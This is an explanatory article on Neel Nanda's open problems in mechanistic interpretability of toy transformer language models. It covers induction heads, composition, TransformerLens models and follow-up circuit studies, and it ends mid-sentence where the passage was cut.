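# Neel Nanda's open problems on toy language models

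## Why Nanda proposed studying very small language models

"The Case for Analysing Toy Language Models" is a post by Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use a trained neural network's weights and activations to work out what algorithm it runs. Nanda published it on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 28 December 2022. It is the second post in his series *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and the first to contain problems. He wrote it for people new to the field who wanted to know where to start. Nanda had earlier worked with the researcher Chris Olah at the AI company Anthropic. When Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP (2023), he was working independently on teaching material for the field and was about to join DeepMind.

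Nanda proposed starting with toy language models. These are transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models, and they are trained on ordinary text as larger ones are, but they have only one to four layers. GPT-3, his example of a large model, has 96. He released twelve toy models with the post, which lists 23 numbered problems.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

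A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A good one gives "Potter" a high probability after the text "Harry Potter shut the door, and Ron waved at Harry".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of around 50,000. (The example treats each word as one token.) It converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers in a small model. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Because each layer adds its output, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have contributed, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

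Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At the final "Harry", a head multiplies the stream by a learned matrix, W_Q, to get a query. It also multiplies the stream at that position and at every earlier one by a second matrix, W_K, to get a key for each position. The dot product of the query with each key is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then averages the streams using those weights, multiplies the average by two more matrices, W_V and then W_O, and adds the result to the stream at "Harry". If x_j is the stream at position j and A_ij is the weight that position i gives it, the head adds W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j at position i. The four matrices always act in pairs, so Elhage and colleagues split each head into two circuits. The QK circuit, made up of W_Q and W_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit,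 made up of W_V and W_O, determines what it copies from there.

Most transformers also have feed-forward layers, called MLP layers, which are made of neurons. At each position separately, a neuron reads one direction of the residual stream, applies a non-linear function, and writes to another direction. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

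Researchers look for circuits, which are small sets of components that together carry out an identifiable algorithm. The search is hard because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated things. Nanda's example, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, is a neuron that responds to pictures of dice and pictures of poets. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. (A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is Python code".) Superposition among neurons makes some of them polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons don't prove that there is superposition, because a layer with no more features than dimensions could still spread each feature over several neurons.

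Nanda recommended two tools to start with. Direct logit attribution measures how much each component's output adds directly to a chosen token's logit. The final residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so the logit for "Potter" splits into one contribution per component. The method is most useful for late layers, because few layers remain to process their outputs. Activation patching works anywhere in the network. The researcher replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run to see whether it matters to the output. For example, one could run the model on "Harry Styles shut the door, and Ron waved at Harry", save the output of a single head, and insert it into the run with "Potter". If the prediction shifts towards "Styles", that head carries information about the surname.

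### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers and studied attention-only models with zero, one and two layers. A transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one. A one-layer model can also use skip trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B → C", in which C becomes more likely after B because A appeared earlier. For example, if "Potter" often follows "Harry" in the training text, a head can learn to attend from "Harry" to any earlier "Potter" and copy it. But this association is stored in the weights, so it doesn't help the model predict a surname for Harry that it never saw in training.

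Two-layer models do something more general, with two heads working in sequence.

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* at "Potter" attends one position back and adds to Potter's stream a vector that encodes "the token before this one was Harry".
2. In the second layer, an *induction head* at the final "Harry" forms a query that matches any position whose stream contains that vector. "Potter" is such a position, so the head attends there.
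3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Potter" into the stream at the final "Harry" and so raises its logit.

This is an example of composition, in which one component uses what an earlier component wrote to the residual stream. Here the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token in the text and has almost no effect.

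This does not depend on which names are involved. To check, Elhage and colleagues fed a model a string of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the token that would come next. The model could not have done this just by knowing which words tend to go together. Yonatan Belinkov, an outside researcher, told Quanta Magazine in 2022 that the work gave a "very nice characterization" of transformers "in the very simple case", which seems a fair description of both its merit and its limit.

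One layer is not enough because all the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them has written to it. A first-layer key at "Potter" can reflect only that token and its position, not the "Harry" before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key one position earlier, in a proportion the head learns. This change gave one-layer models the ability to use earlier text, which they otherwise lacked.

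*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) also provides a proof. It shows that a one-layer transformer with h heads, m dimensions and p bits of numerical precision can do the task on n tokens only if the product hmp grows at least in proportion to n, whereas two layers need only a fixed number of heads and dimensions and about log n bits. In the proof, Alice holds a string of k bits, and Bob holds a position in the string and must name the bit there. If Alice's bits are interleaved with markers from Bob, the correct induction output at the end of the sequence is the bit that Bob needs. But a single attention layer computes a ratio of sums, and Alice's tokens enter it only through totals that she can send to Bob in roughly hmp bits. Bob can't always answer correctly unless Alice sends at least k bits, so hmp cannot be much smaller than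 k. The bound is less restrictive at realistic sizes than the paper's title suggests. With 8 heads, 512 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, hmp is about 65,000, far above a context of a thousand tokens, so the bound doesn't rule out a one-layer model of that size doing the task, and the claim that it can't rests on experiments.

### Nanda's argument

The simplest reason to study toy models is that progress is easier. People can read a model's inputs and outputs, and a toy model has little room between the two for strange complications to build up. Nanda raised the obvious objection that the final goal is to understand real models, ideally very large ones, rather than two-layer models. He thought this objection was fair and gave two answers.

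Nanda proposed studying small models partly because they may contain circuits that recur in large ones, along with patterns that make those circuits easy to spot. This depends on universality, the hypothesis that the same circuits turn up in different models. He wrote that induction heads, his main example, occur in every model he and his colleagues had looked at and form suddenly during training. He also wrote that they seem to be the main way transformers use text from far back, and a core mechanism behind translation and few-shot learning (doing a new task from a few examples in the prompt). Knowing about them had already helped researchers work out how a larger model, GPT-2 Small, picks the right name to end a sentence like "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to". In his glossary, Nanda is more guarded about universality in general. He thinks the stronger version, in which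 a modest family of circuits reflects deep principles of how networks learn, is probably false.

His other reason, which he found "less clear", is that studying toy models teaches researchers which concepts, tools and intuitions work. The 2021 study had improved his own understanding of transformers, especially through its view of the residual stream as the central object and its split into QK and OV circuits. But some techniques that work well in toy models had carried over less well, and the small cases could be misleading. He was most excited about studying MLP neurons, which Elhage and colleagues had largely failed to understand. They noted that MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Nanda observed that nobody had yet published a single fully understood transformer neuron, and a one- or two-layer model seemed like the place to find the first.

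Nanda guessed that lessons from small models generalise well enough to justify significant work, provided researchers keep checking whether they do. He called whether they generalise an important and non-obvious scientific question, and expected to learn something if he was wrong. The case for recurring circuits was the stronger of his two answers, but it relied very heavily on one circuit.

### Induction heads in larger models

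Nanda's evidence in 2022 came mostly from a study by Olsson and colleagues, which he co-authored. They tracked 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the models' use of context improved sharply in the same period. The researchers measured this by the gap in loss (prediction error) between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. The opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* shows the change. Models became better at finishing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because each earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley". In small models, deleting induction heads reduced the benefit of context. The researchers did not run this test on their full-scale models and rated their evidence there as correlational, a limitation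 Nanda reflected in his post with the word "seem".

There is now little doubt that induction heads recur across models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong ones in all eight small open models tested, with scores between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Deleting the MLP layer beside the top head damaged copying at least as much as deleting the head itself, so even copying does not depend on attention alone.

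Evidence from few-shot learning weakens the claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads, which Eric Todd and colleagues described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), have outputs that encode the task a prompt demonstrates, such as "give the capital", and can trigger that task in a prompt without useful examples. The two kinds of head hardly overlap, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. Earlier deletion experiments had not controlled for this correlation, so Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy then fell about as little as when they removed heads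 at random. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

On the older measure, the gap between the 50th and 500th token, induction heads instead mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as size increased. The results therefore support Nanda's claim about text from far back better than his claim about few-shot learning. Size also matters for the toy-model argument, because the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model. Someone who studied only that model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the large ones. Yin and Steinhardt interpret their results as evidence against strong versions of universality. They thank Nanda, among others, for feedback.

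Some evidence points the other way. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), deleting all the induction heads reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and badly hurt it in one with 3 billion, while deleting the same number of other heads had little effect. But the task was to predict synthetic token sequences from their earlier parts, which is much closer to copying than naming a capital city is, so the result is consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's.

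Induction heads might still matter as a stage in training. Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and never saw the reverse, and they conjectured that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the other. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) challenges that idea. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model while leaving out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. After 5,000 steps the model completed repeated random sequences 13.3% of the time, against 93.7% for a normally trained model. The sudden jump never came, and only one head became a strong prefix-matcher, against 12 of 128 in the normal model. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks that call for more than copying, the two models' final scores were 19.5% and 20.6%. When the researchers kept the answer out of the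 prompt's examples, the altered model scored higher, 22.1% to 15.1%, and it still developed function-vector heads. These accuracies are low, the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind, and some induction behaviour remained, so a weak form of the conjecture could still be right.

The balance also depends on how a model gets its layers. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found Yin and Steinhardt's pattern in three new models of the 3-billion-parameter class. One of these began training with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers. Ten of the final model's twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads that already did induction when it had four layers. When the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, this model lost more few-shot performance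 than the conventionally trained one, though function-vector heads still mattered more in both.

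## The twelve models and the 23 problems

### The models

Nanda trained three versions of a small transformer at each depth from one to four layers. The attention-only version has no MLP layers. The other two have MLP layers and differ only in their activation function, the non-linear step inside each neuron. One uses GELU, a standard choice, and the other uses SoLU, which researchers at Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to interpret.

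GELU acts on each neuron separately, passing large positive inputs almost unchanged and reducing negative ones to nearly zero. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by a softmax taken over the whole layer, so strongly active neurons suppress weak ones. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the example of four neurons whose inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). An input concentrated on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), barely changes, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. This penalises spreading a feature over many neurons. In blinded tests, people could quickly find an explanation for 60% of neurons in SoLU models, against 35% in ordinary ones, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. On its own, SoLU also made models perform like ones 30–50% smaller. The researchers fixed this by adding a normalisation step, but that step scales small activations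 back up. They suspected that this lets some superposition back in, so a SoLU neuron that seems to represent a single feature may also represent others.

Readers can load the models through TransformerLens, a software library that Nanda wrote for this kind of research. According to the library's reference guide, the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, all twelve models have a residual stream of 512 dimensions and were trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% of them web text and 20% Python code. Nanda also saved about 200 checkpoints (copies of the weights) during each training run, with more of them near the start.

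The checkpoints let researchers watch a circuit form. As a quick demonstration, Nanda gave five checkpoints of the two-layer SoLU model random 384-token sequences, each repeated once, and measured how well the model predicted the repeat. Its predictions improved sharply between about 200 and 500 million tokens of training. That is much earlier than the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues reported for induction heads, and Nanda did not know why.

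Nanda trained models of equal depth from the same random starting weights, with the data in the same order. A difference between the one-layer GELU and SoLU models, for example, is therefore unlikely to come from one having luckier starting weights. But he trained only one model of each design, so the difference might not reappear with other starting weights.

A single line of code loads a model by name, here the one-layer SoLU model:

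`model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("solu-1l")`

The other names, such as `gelu-2l` and `attn-only-4l`, follow the same pattern. Adding `checkpoint_index=25` loads an earlier checkpoint. The repository for the one-layer GELU model, Nanda's *GELU_1L512W_C4_Code*, also contains the weights from before training.

The models need a special beginning-of-sequence token at the start of every input, because they always had one in training and will probably break without it. An attention head always has to attend to some token, and when no token is relevant to its function, it usually attends to the first one. TransformerLens adds the beginning-of-sequence token by default. Even GPT-2 Small, which was trained without one, performs better with it. On a sentence about Claire and Mary, the model favoured the right name by 6.8 logits with the token and by 2.8 without it.

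The loading command still works, but Larson, the library's main maintainer, plans to keep it only through version 3 and remove it in the next major version. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced its replacement, TransformerBridge, which wraps a model's existing code instead of rebuilding the model inside the library. The migration guide doesn't mention the toy models, so the old command is the safer way to load them.

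### The ratings and the full list

Nanda rated each problem by difficulty and called the ratings rough, subjective guesses.

- **A** is a good beginner's problem, which might take a few days to two weeks after some preparation.
- **B** is approachable for a beginner but a substantial project, likely to take at least several weeks.
- **C** is harder or vaguer, and could fill an internship of two or three months.
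- **D** is an ambitious idea that someone would first have to turn into a project.

A range such as B–C means that a problem has an easier and a harder version, or that it leaves a lot of room to go deeper. A star marks the problems Nanda found most exciting. None of the 23 problems is rated D or plain A, and 16 are rated plain B.

Some stored copies of the post omit problem 1.3. It appears in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, which Jay Bailey made so that readers could find collaborators and existing work. The spreadsheet includes the difficulty ratings but not the stars.

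| No. | Problem | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Reverse engineer a neuron in a one-layer model as deeply as possible | B–C ★ |
| 1.2 | Work out which direction should activate a neuron's feature, and compare it with the direction the neuron reads | B ★ |
| 1.3 | Find and reverse engineer trigram neurons, such as "ice cream → sundae" | B |
| 1.4 | Look for the kinds of neuron described in *Softmax Linear Units*, such as one for base64 (binary data written as letters and digits) | B ★ |
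| 1.5 | Reverse engineer a neuron in a model with two or more layers | C ★ |
| 1.6 | Search Neuroscope for interesting neurons | A–B |
| 1.7 | Find polysemantic neurons in Neuroscope and investigate them | A–B |
| 1.8 | Find neurons whose behaviour a short piece of code can match, and compare the two on a lot of text | B |
| 1.9 | Find out how three- and four-layer attention-only models differ from two-layer ones | B–C ★ |
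| 1.10 | Use composition scores to find pairs of heads that work together | B ★ |
| 1.11 | Look for composition in the heads' activations | B ★ |
| 1.12 | Delete one head at a time and see which matter, apart from induction heads | B ★ |
| 1.13 | Find a task that needs one more layer, and the circuit that does it | B–C ★ |
| 1.14 | Compare one-layer models with and without MLPs | B ★ |
| 1.15 | Compare two-layer and one-layer SoLU models | B ★ |
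| 1.16 | Compare one-layer GELU and SoLU models | B |
| 1.17 | Analyse how a larger model fixes a smaller one's bugs | B ★ |
| 1.18 | Does an MLP layer fix the skip trigram bugs of a one-layer model? | B ★ |
| 1.19 | Does a third attention layer fix induction on words split into two tokens? | B ★ |
| 1.20 | Does it fix induction when a token has had several different continuations? | B |
| 1.21 | Does it stop induction at the end of a repeated string? | B |
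| 1.22 | Does a two-layer model with MLPs fix the errors in 1.19–1.21? | B |
| 1.23 | Choose any text the models predict well and find out how they do it | A–C |

### Neurons

A neuron is easiest to study in a one-layer model because no later layer uses its output. The neuron adds a vector to the residual stream, which the model converts directly into logits. Multiplying that vector by the final matrix shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. The neuron's input is also simple, since the stream contains only the vectors for the token and its position, plus whatever the attention heads have added. In a deeper model, later heads and neurons can use the neuron's output, so its direct effect on the logits may be a small part of what it does.

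Trigram neurons show what an MLP layer can contribute, because a single neuron can test for two things at once. As an invented example, suppose a neuron's input gets +4 if the previous token is "ice", +4 if the current token is "cream", and a constant −6. The total is 2 if both are true, −2 if only one is, and −6 if neither is. GELU turns these totals into about 2, −0.05 and 0, so the neuron is active only for "ice cream", and its output can raise the logit for "sundae".

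It would still be easy to overestimate the neuron's role, because an attention head could also make "sundae" more likely by attending from "cream" to an earlier "ice", which is a skip trigram. For problem 1.2, Nanda therefore advised checking that neither a skip trigram nor a bigram (a prediction from the current token alone) could easily have the same effect.

To find neurons worth this effort, Nanda built Neuroscope, a website that shows the text that most activates each neuron in several models, including the toy SoLU models. If a neuron's top examples are all base64 strings, that suggests it detects base64. If they fall into unrelated groups, the neuron is probably polysemantic. In his glossary, Nanda calls top examples weak evidence. Earlier researchers had found that the same neuron's top examples can show one clear pattern in one dataset and a different one in another, and a neuron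 may also respond moderately to other things. Problem 1.8 is a better test because it covers all the text, including passages where the neuron should not activate.

A reader of the post commented that they had loaded `solu-1l` and felt lost because they had no particular behaviour to look for. Nanda suggested running it alongside `attn-only-1l` and looking for tokens that the SoLU model predicts much better, since the MLP layer probably matters there. He would treat any log probability below −6 (a probability of about 0.25%) as −6, because otherwise the search would mostly find tokens on which the attention-only model was very wrong.

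### What another layer adds

Induction heads need two layers. In Problem 1.9, Nanda asks what becomes possible with three or four, and in particular whether any circuit has three levels of composition. He also asks what the next most important structure is after induction heads.

Problem 1.10 starts from the weights. In their 2021 study, Elhage and colleagues measured how well a later head is placed to read what an earlier head writes. If O is the earlier head's output matrix and I is the later head's input matrix, the composition score is

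‖OI‖ / (‖O‖ ‖I‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. O is the earlier head's combined OV matrix. For the later head's queries, I is its combined QK matrix; for its keys, I is the transpose of that matrix; and for its values, I is its OV matrix. (Nanda writes vectors as rows, so the earlier matrix goes on the left.)

Imagine a residual stream with only two dimensions:

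```
O = [1 0]     I = [1 0]     J = [0 0]
    [0 0]         [0 0]         [0 1]
```

O writes only to the first dimension, and I reads only from it. Their product is the same matrix again, and all three norms are 1, so the score is 1. J reads only from the second dimension, so OJ is all zeros and the score is 0.

Real scores cover a much narrower range. If both matrices acted equally on the same 64 dimensions, the score would be 1/√64, or about 0.13, even though the later head would read everything the earlier one wrote. Two unrelated matrices in a stream of 512 dimensions would typically score about 1/√512, or 0.04. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the score expected from random matrices. In their two-layer model, the only substantial composition was between the previous-token head and the keys of the induction heads. They later corrected their diagram of the scores because of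 a bug in their linear algebra code.

Nanda was not confident that the score works well in general. In his experience, it works for induction heads in toy models but is poor at finding composition in the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to pick the right name in a sentence. He expected it to work best when both heads mainly compose with each other, and to fail when they do many things and compose only some of the time. This is a serious weakness for problem 1.10 because nobody yet knows what the heads in the deeper models do.

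Problem 1.11 is to use the activations instead, measuring how much of a later head's query, key or value vector comes from one earlier head on actual text. Problem 1.12 is even more direct, and involves deleting a head and measuring how much worse the model predicts. In the notebook's demonstration, deleting one first-layer head of GPT-2 Small raised the loss on a single sentence from 4.0 to 5.5. A small effect is harder to interpret, because in GPT-2 Small other heads sometimes take over from a deleted one.

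For problem 1.13, Nanda suggested running two models that differ by one layer on a lot of text, finding the tokens where their predictions differ most, and looking for the circuit that causes the difference.

### Fixing the bugs of smaller models

Small models make some errors because of their architecture, which gives researchers something specific to look for in larger models. Problem 1.18 concerns one such error in one-layer attention-only models. Suppose a single head has learned "keep … in → mind" and "keep … at → bay". Its OV circuit determines what "keep" adds to the logits, and this does not depend on whether the attending word is "in" or "at", so the head also promotes "keep … in → bay" and "keep … at → mind".

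In an example with invented numbers, full attention to "keep" adds 5 to the logit for "mind" and 4 to the logit for "bay". The attention weight on "keep" is 0.8 from "in" and 0.6 from "at".

| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |
| keep … at | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |

The head makes "keep … in bay" more likely, and after "at" it even boosts "mind" more than "bay". Changing the attention weights can't help, because they scale both columns together. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models. They thought sharing a head was probably still worthwhile overall, but did not measure how much the errors worsened the models' predictions.

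Other parts of the model can reduce this error. The word "at" could raise "bay" by itself, or a second head could take over one of the phrases. An MLP layer offers a cleaner fix. Like the "ice cream" neuron above, one of its neurons could respond only when "keep" appeared earlier and the current word is "in", and then raise "mind" and lower "bay". Problem 1.18 is to find out whether trained models do this.

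Problems 1.19 to 1.21 concern errors in induction. The first comes from the way models split text into tokens. " Claire" with a leading space is one token, but "Claire" at the start of a text is two, "Cl|aire". Suppose a text opens with "Claire Jones" and later mentions " Claire" again. An induction head looks for a position that follows an earlier " Claire", but "Jones" follows "aire", so there is no match. Three layers would be enough to fix this. In one possible design, a first-layer head combines "Cl" and "aire" into one representation, a second-layer head passes it on to "Jones", and a third-layer induction head finds it there. Nanda warned readers to check first that a two-layer model really fails. Elhage and colleagues had already seen one-layer models handle the reverse case, in which a head attends from the fragment "R" back to " Ralph" and predicts "alph".

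The error in 1.20 arises when different tokens have followed earlier occurrences of the current token. If a text mentions Mr Smith and then Mr Jones, an induction head at the next "Mr" typically spreads its attention over both surnames. A better circuit would use more of the context, such as the words before "Mr". In 1.21, induction continues for too long. When a character repeats an earlier line of dialogue, copying is useful up to the closing quotation mark, but the next sentence will probably be new. A better circuit would switch off at tokens such as closing quotation marks, full stops and exclamation marks.

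### How Nanda advised working

Nanda advised finding something a toy model predicts well and then working out how it does so. He recommended starting with Python, which is much more structured than ordinary prose. He also suggested trying many inputs, editing them to see how the predictions change, and then settling on a short, clean example of the behaviour.

The answer should be a single token. Given the first token of a longer answer, the rest is much easier to predict and may depend on a different, simpler circuit. If two possible answers share their first token, predicting it would not show which one the model had computed.

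The best examples come in pairs. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" should continue with "Paris", and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". Ideally the two prompts have the same number of tokens. The researcher measures the logit difference, which is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". This equals the difference between the two log probabilities, because the model computes log probabilities by subtracting the same quantity from every logit. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a circuit that predicts European capitals in general, cancels out.

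Using both prompts also helps correct for any general bias the model has toward one answer. In the notebook, GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and Mary hands a bottle of milk to someone. It favours "John", the right answer, by 4.3 logits. When John hands over the milk instead, it favours "Mary" by only 2.7. Part of the gap may come from a built-in bias, since one constant term in the model favours "John" by 1.3 logits whatever the text. The average of the two results, 3.5 logits, is a fairer measure of how well the model does the task.

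Activation patching also needs such a pair. Direct logit attribution is especially useful in attention-only models, because heads in the last layer can affect only the output.

Nanda also stressed looking for inputs where the model fails, because it is easy to invent an elaborate explanation for something simple. A model that completes the Eiffel Tower sentence correctly might have looked up a fact about the tower, or it might have learned only the skip trigram "Eiffel … in → Paris". The text "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The Colosseum is in" can distinguish the two, because the skip trigram still favours "Paris".

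## How newcomers used the list, and what they found about attention heads

In his advice, Nanda assumes that the researcher already has a behaviour to study, but the reader who had loaded `solu-1l` and felt lost did not have one. Nanda's tutorial on how GPT-2 Small picks the right name to end a sentence (indirect object identification) supplied both the task and the measure of success. With a toy model, the reader could list possible abilities and test each one, but would find only those they had already thought of.

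Nanda suggested browsing Neuroscope until a neuron pointed to a specific task. Ideally, the model would do the task fairly reliably, the prompts would be regular enough to generate in bulk, and a programmer could write code to solve it. He called this strategy "maximising surface area", or looking at so much of the model's behaviour that something interesting eventually turns up. He had also built a tool that shows the ten most likely predictions at every token of a text.

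### A circuit for Python docstrings

Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak found a task of this kind in 2023, while Nanda was supervising them in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. Taking their cue from his list, they ran `attn-only-4l` and the three-layer attention-only model on Python code and looked for text that the larger model predicted much better. (Some summaries wrongly give the model as GPT-2 Small.)

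The clearest case was the docstring, a description that programmers put at the top of a function. In one common style, each argument gets a line that begins with `:param` and the argument's name. The lines normally follow the order of the arguments in the function's definition, so the next name is predictable. On randomly generated functions, the four-layer model predicted the next name correctly about 75% of the time.

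A model could do this without matching any names. It could count the `:param` lines, or take the earliest argument that the docstring had not yet used. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that the model does count lines to some extent. To study name-matching alone, they added extra arguments to the definition, as in this example:

```
def run(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option):
    """Short description.

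    :param state: first item
    :param size: second item
    :param
```

The right answer is `shape`, because it comes after `size` in the definition. Counting lines would give `state`, and taking the earliest unused name would give `files`. On prompts like this, the model ranked the right name above the wrong ones 56% of the time, against 17% by chance. The right name's logit was on average only 0.5 above that of the highest-scoring wrong name.

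Heimersheim and Janiak then used activation patching on a batch of 50 prompts. They took activations from a run with some words replaced at random and inserted them into a run on the original prompt. Many tutorials patch in the other direction, inserting original activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim pointed out that this misses a head when the model needs two heads at once, because restoring only one of them is not enough.

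They used three corruptions. In the table, head 3.6 means head 6 in layer 3. Both counts start from zero, so layer 3 is the fourth and last layer.

| Words replaced | Route the patching revealed |
|---|---|
| `shape` in the definition | From `shape` to the final `param`, through heads 3.0 and 3.6 |
| `state` and `size` in the definition | From `size` to the comma after it, through head 1.4, and on to `shape`, through head 2.0 |
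| `state` and `size` in the docstring | From `size` to the final `param`, through head 1.4 |

The routes fit together as follows.

1. In the definition, heads 1.4 and 2.0 pass information about `size` along to `shape`. The residual stream at `shape` then contains the information that `size` came shortly before.
2. In the docstring, head 1.4 works as an induction head and copies information about `size` to the final `param`. The previous-token head that it relies on is probably 0.2.
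3. In the last layer, heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the information about `size` at the final position to find `shape`, and copy that name to the output.

Heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend to all the argument names and give the right one only about twice as much weight, which is consistent with the model's narrow margin.

In the second step, `state` and `size` both follow an earlier `param`, yet head 1.4 attends more to the more recent name. Swapping the two names' position vectors barely changed this. The position information seems to come from head 0.4, which gives every earlier position roughly the same score and so spreads its attention evenly. The first token gets about a tenth of that attention at position 10 and a fiftieth at position 50, so later heads can use its weight as a measure of how far into the text a token is. When Heimersheim and Janiak swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at the two names,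 head 1.4 attended more to the earlier name instead.

Each route to the answer runs through three heads in sequence, one more than an induction circuit, so the answer to Nanda's question about three levels of composition (problem 1.9) is yes. The study is a less satisfying answer to problem 1.13, which asks for a task that needs an extra layer, because three levels should fit into three layers. Heimersheim and Janiak thought it was a coincidence that only the four-layer model had learned the task. Nanda, who had trained the models on only about 4 billion tokens of Python, suggested that the three-layer one might have lacked data or capacity. The three-layer GELU model can do the task, but it has MLP layers, so this doesn't settle whether three layers of attention alone would be enough.

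The circuit is also incomplete. Heimersheim and Janiak estimated that it recovers at most half of the model's performance. When they replaced the output of every head outside a set of eight, the model chose correctly 42% of the time. Adding three more heads to the set raised this to 58%, slightly above the full model's score. Removing two heads from the full model raised its score to 72%, so some heads reduce its accuracy.

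*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which Heimersheim co-wrote, tested the circuit with an algorithm that removes connections that have little effect on the output. The algorithm recovered heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6, which supports the main route. But with only the original eight heads intact, the average logit difference fell from 0.48 to −0.62, meaning that a wrong name usually scored higher than the right one. A circuit that the algorithm found scored 0.32 with only 98 connections, compared with 464 among the eight heads. The manual analysis therefore identified mostly the right heads, but missed others that the model needs to answer correctly.

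Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, later used the docstring task on eight larger models, training a small add-on to each so that a behaviour would depend on fewer connections. Compared with the best method that leaves the weights unchanged, this made induction circuits about 18 times smaller on average, but docstring circuits only 2.7 times smaller.

### One head with several jobs

Head 1.4 appears twice in the docstring circuit, once passing information from a recent token and once doing induction. Janiak and others followed this up in *Polysemantic Attention Head in a 4-Layer Transformer*. They ran the model on 5,000 prompts from its training data and collected about 5 million rows of head 1.4's attention, each showing where the head attends from one token. They labelled a row with a simple behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention. Attending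 to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by inactivity, but a large share of rows matched none of the behaviours.

Some of the unlabelled rows had their own clear pattern. The head often attends from a new line of code to an earlier line with deeper indentation. The researchers built prompts for this behaviour and two others, then forced the head to attend only to the beginning-of-sequence token from the relevant position.

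| Behaviour | Prompts | Top prediction correct, before → after | Probability of correct token, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

All three behaviours matter to the model's predictions. But the researchers designed the prompts to bring them out, so the percentages don't show how much each matters in ordinary text.

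The current token does not determine which behaviour appears. When that token is a comma, head 1.4 usually attends to recent tokens, but in the docstring study it switched to induction when an equals sign came just before, perhaps to handle default values such as `size=None`. Janiak and the others suspected that the model reuses the head to save parameters, but made little progress in working out how the head switches.

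A researcher who had seen head 1.4 only at the final `param` in the docstring would have called it an induction head. The label would be correct there but misleading elsewhere. Much circuit research names heads this way, after their behaviour on one narrow task. It is safer to treat such names as descriptions of what a head does in a particular circuit than as descriptions of the head in general.

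### When direct logit attribution misleads

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a problem with one of the two tools that Nanda had recommended to beginners. They studied the toy model `gelu-4l`, the four-layer GELU model. Rager describes the work as the group's final project on ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers.

Direct logit attribution treats whatever a head writes to the residual stream as if it stayed there until the end. Elhage and colleagues had speculated in 2021 that this might be false. Many more components write to the stream than it has dimensions, so later components might make room by erasing information the model no longer needs.

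To look for erasure, Janiak and colleagues measured how much of one vector b is present in another vector a:

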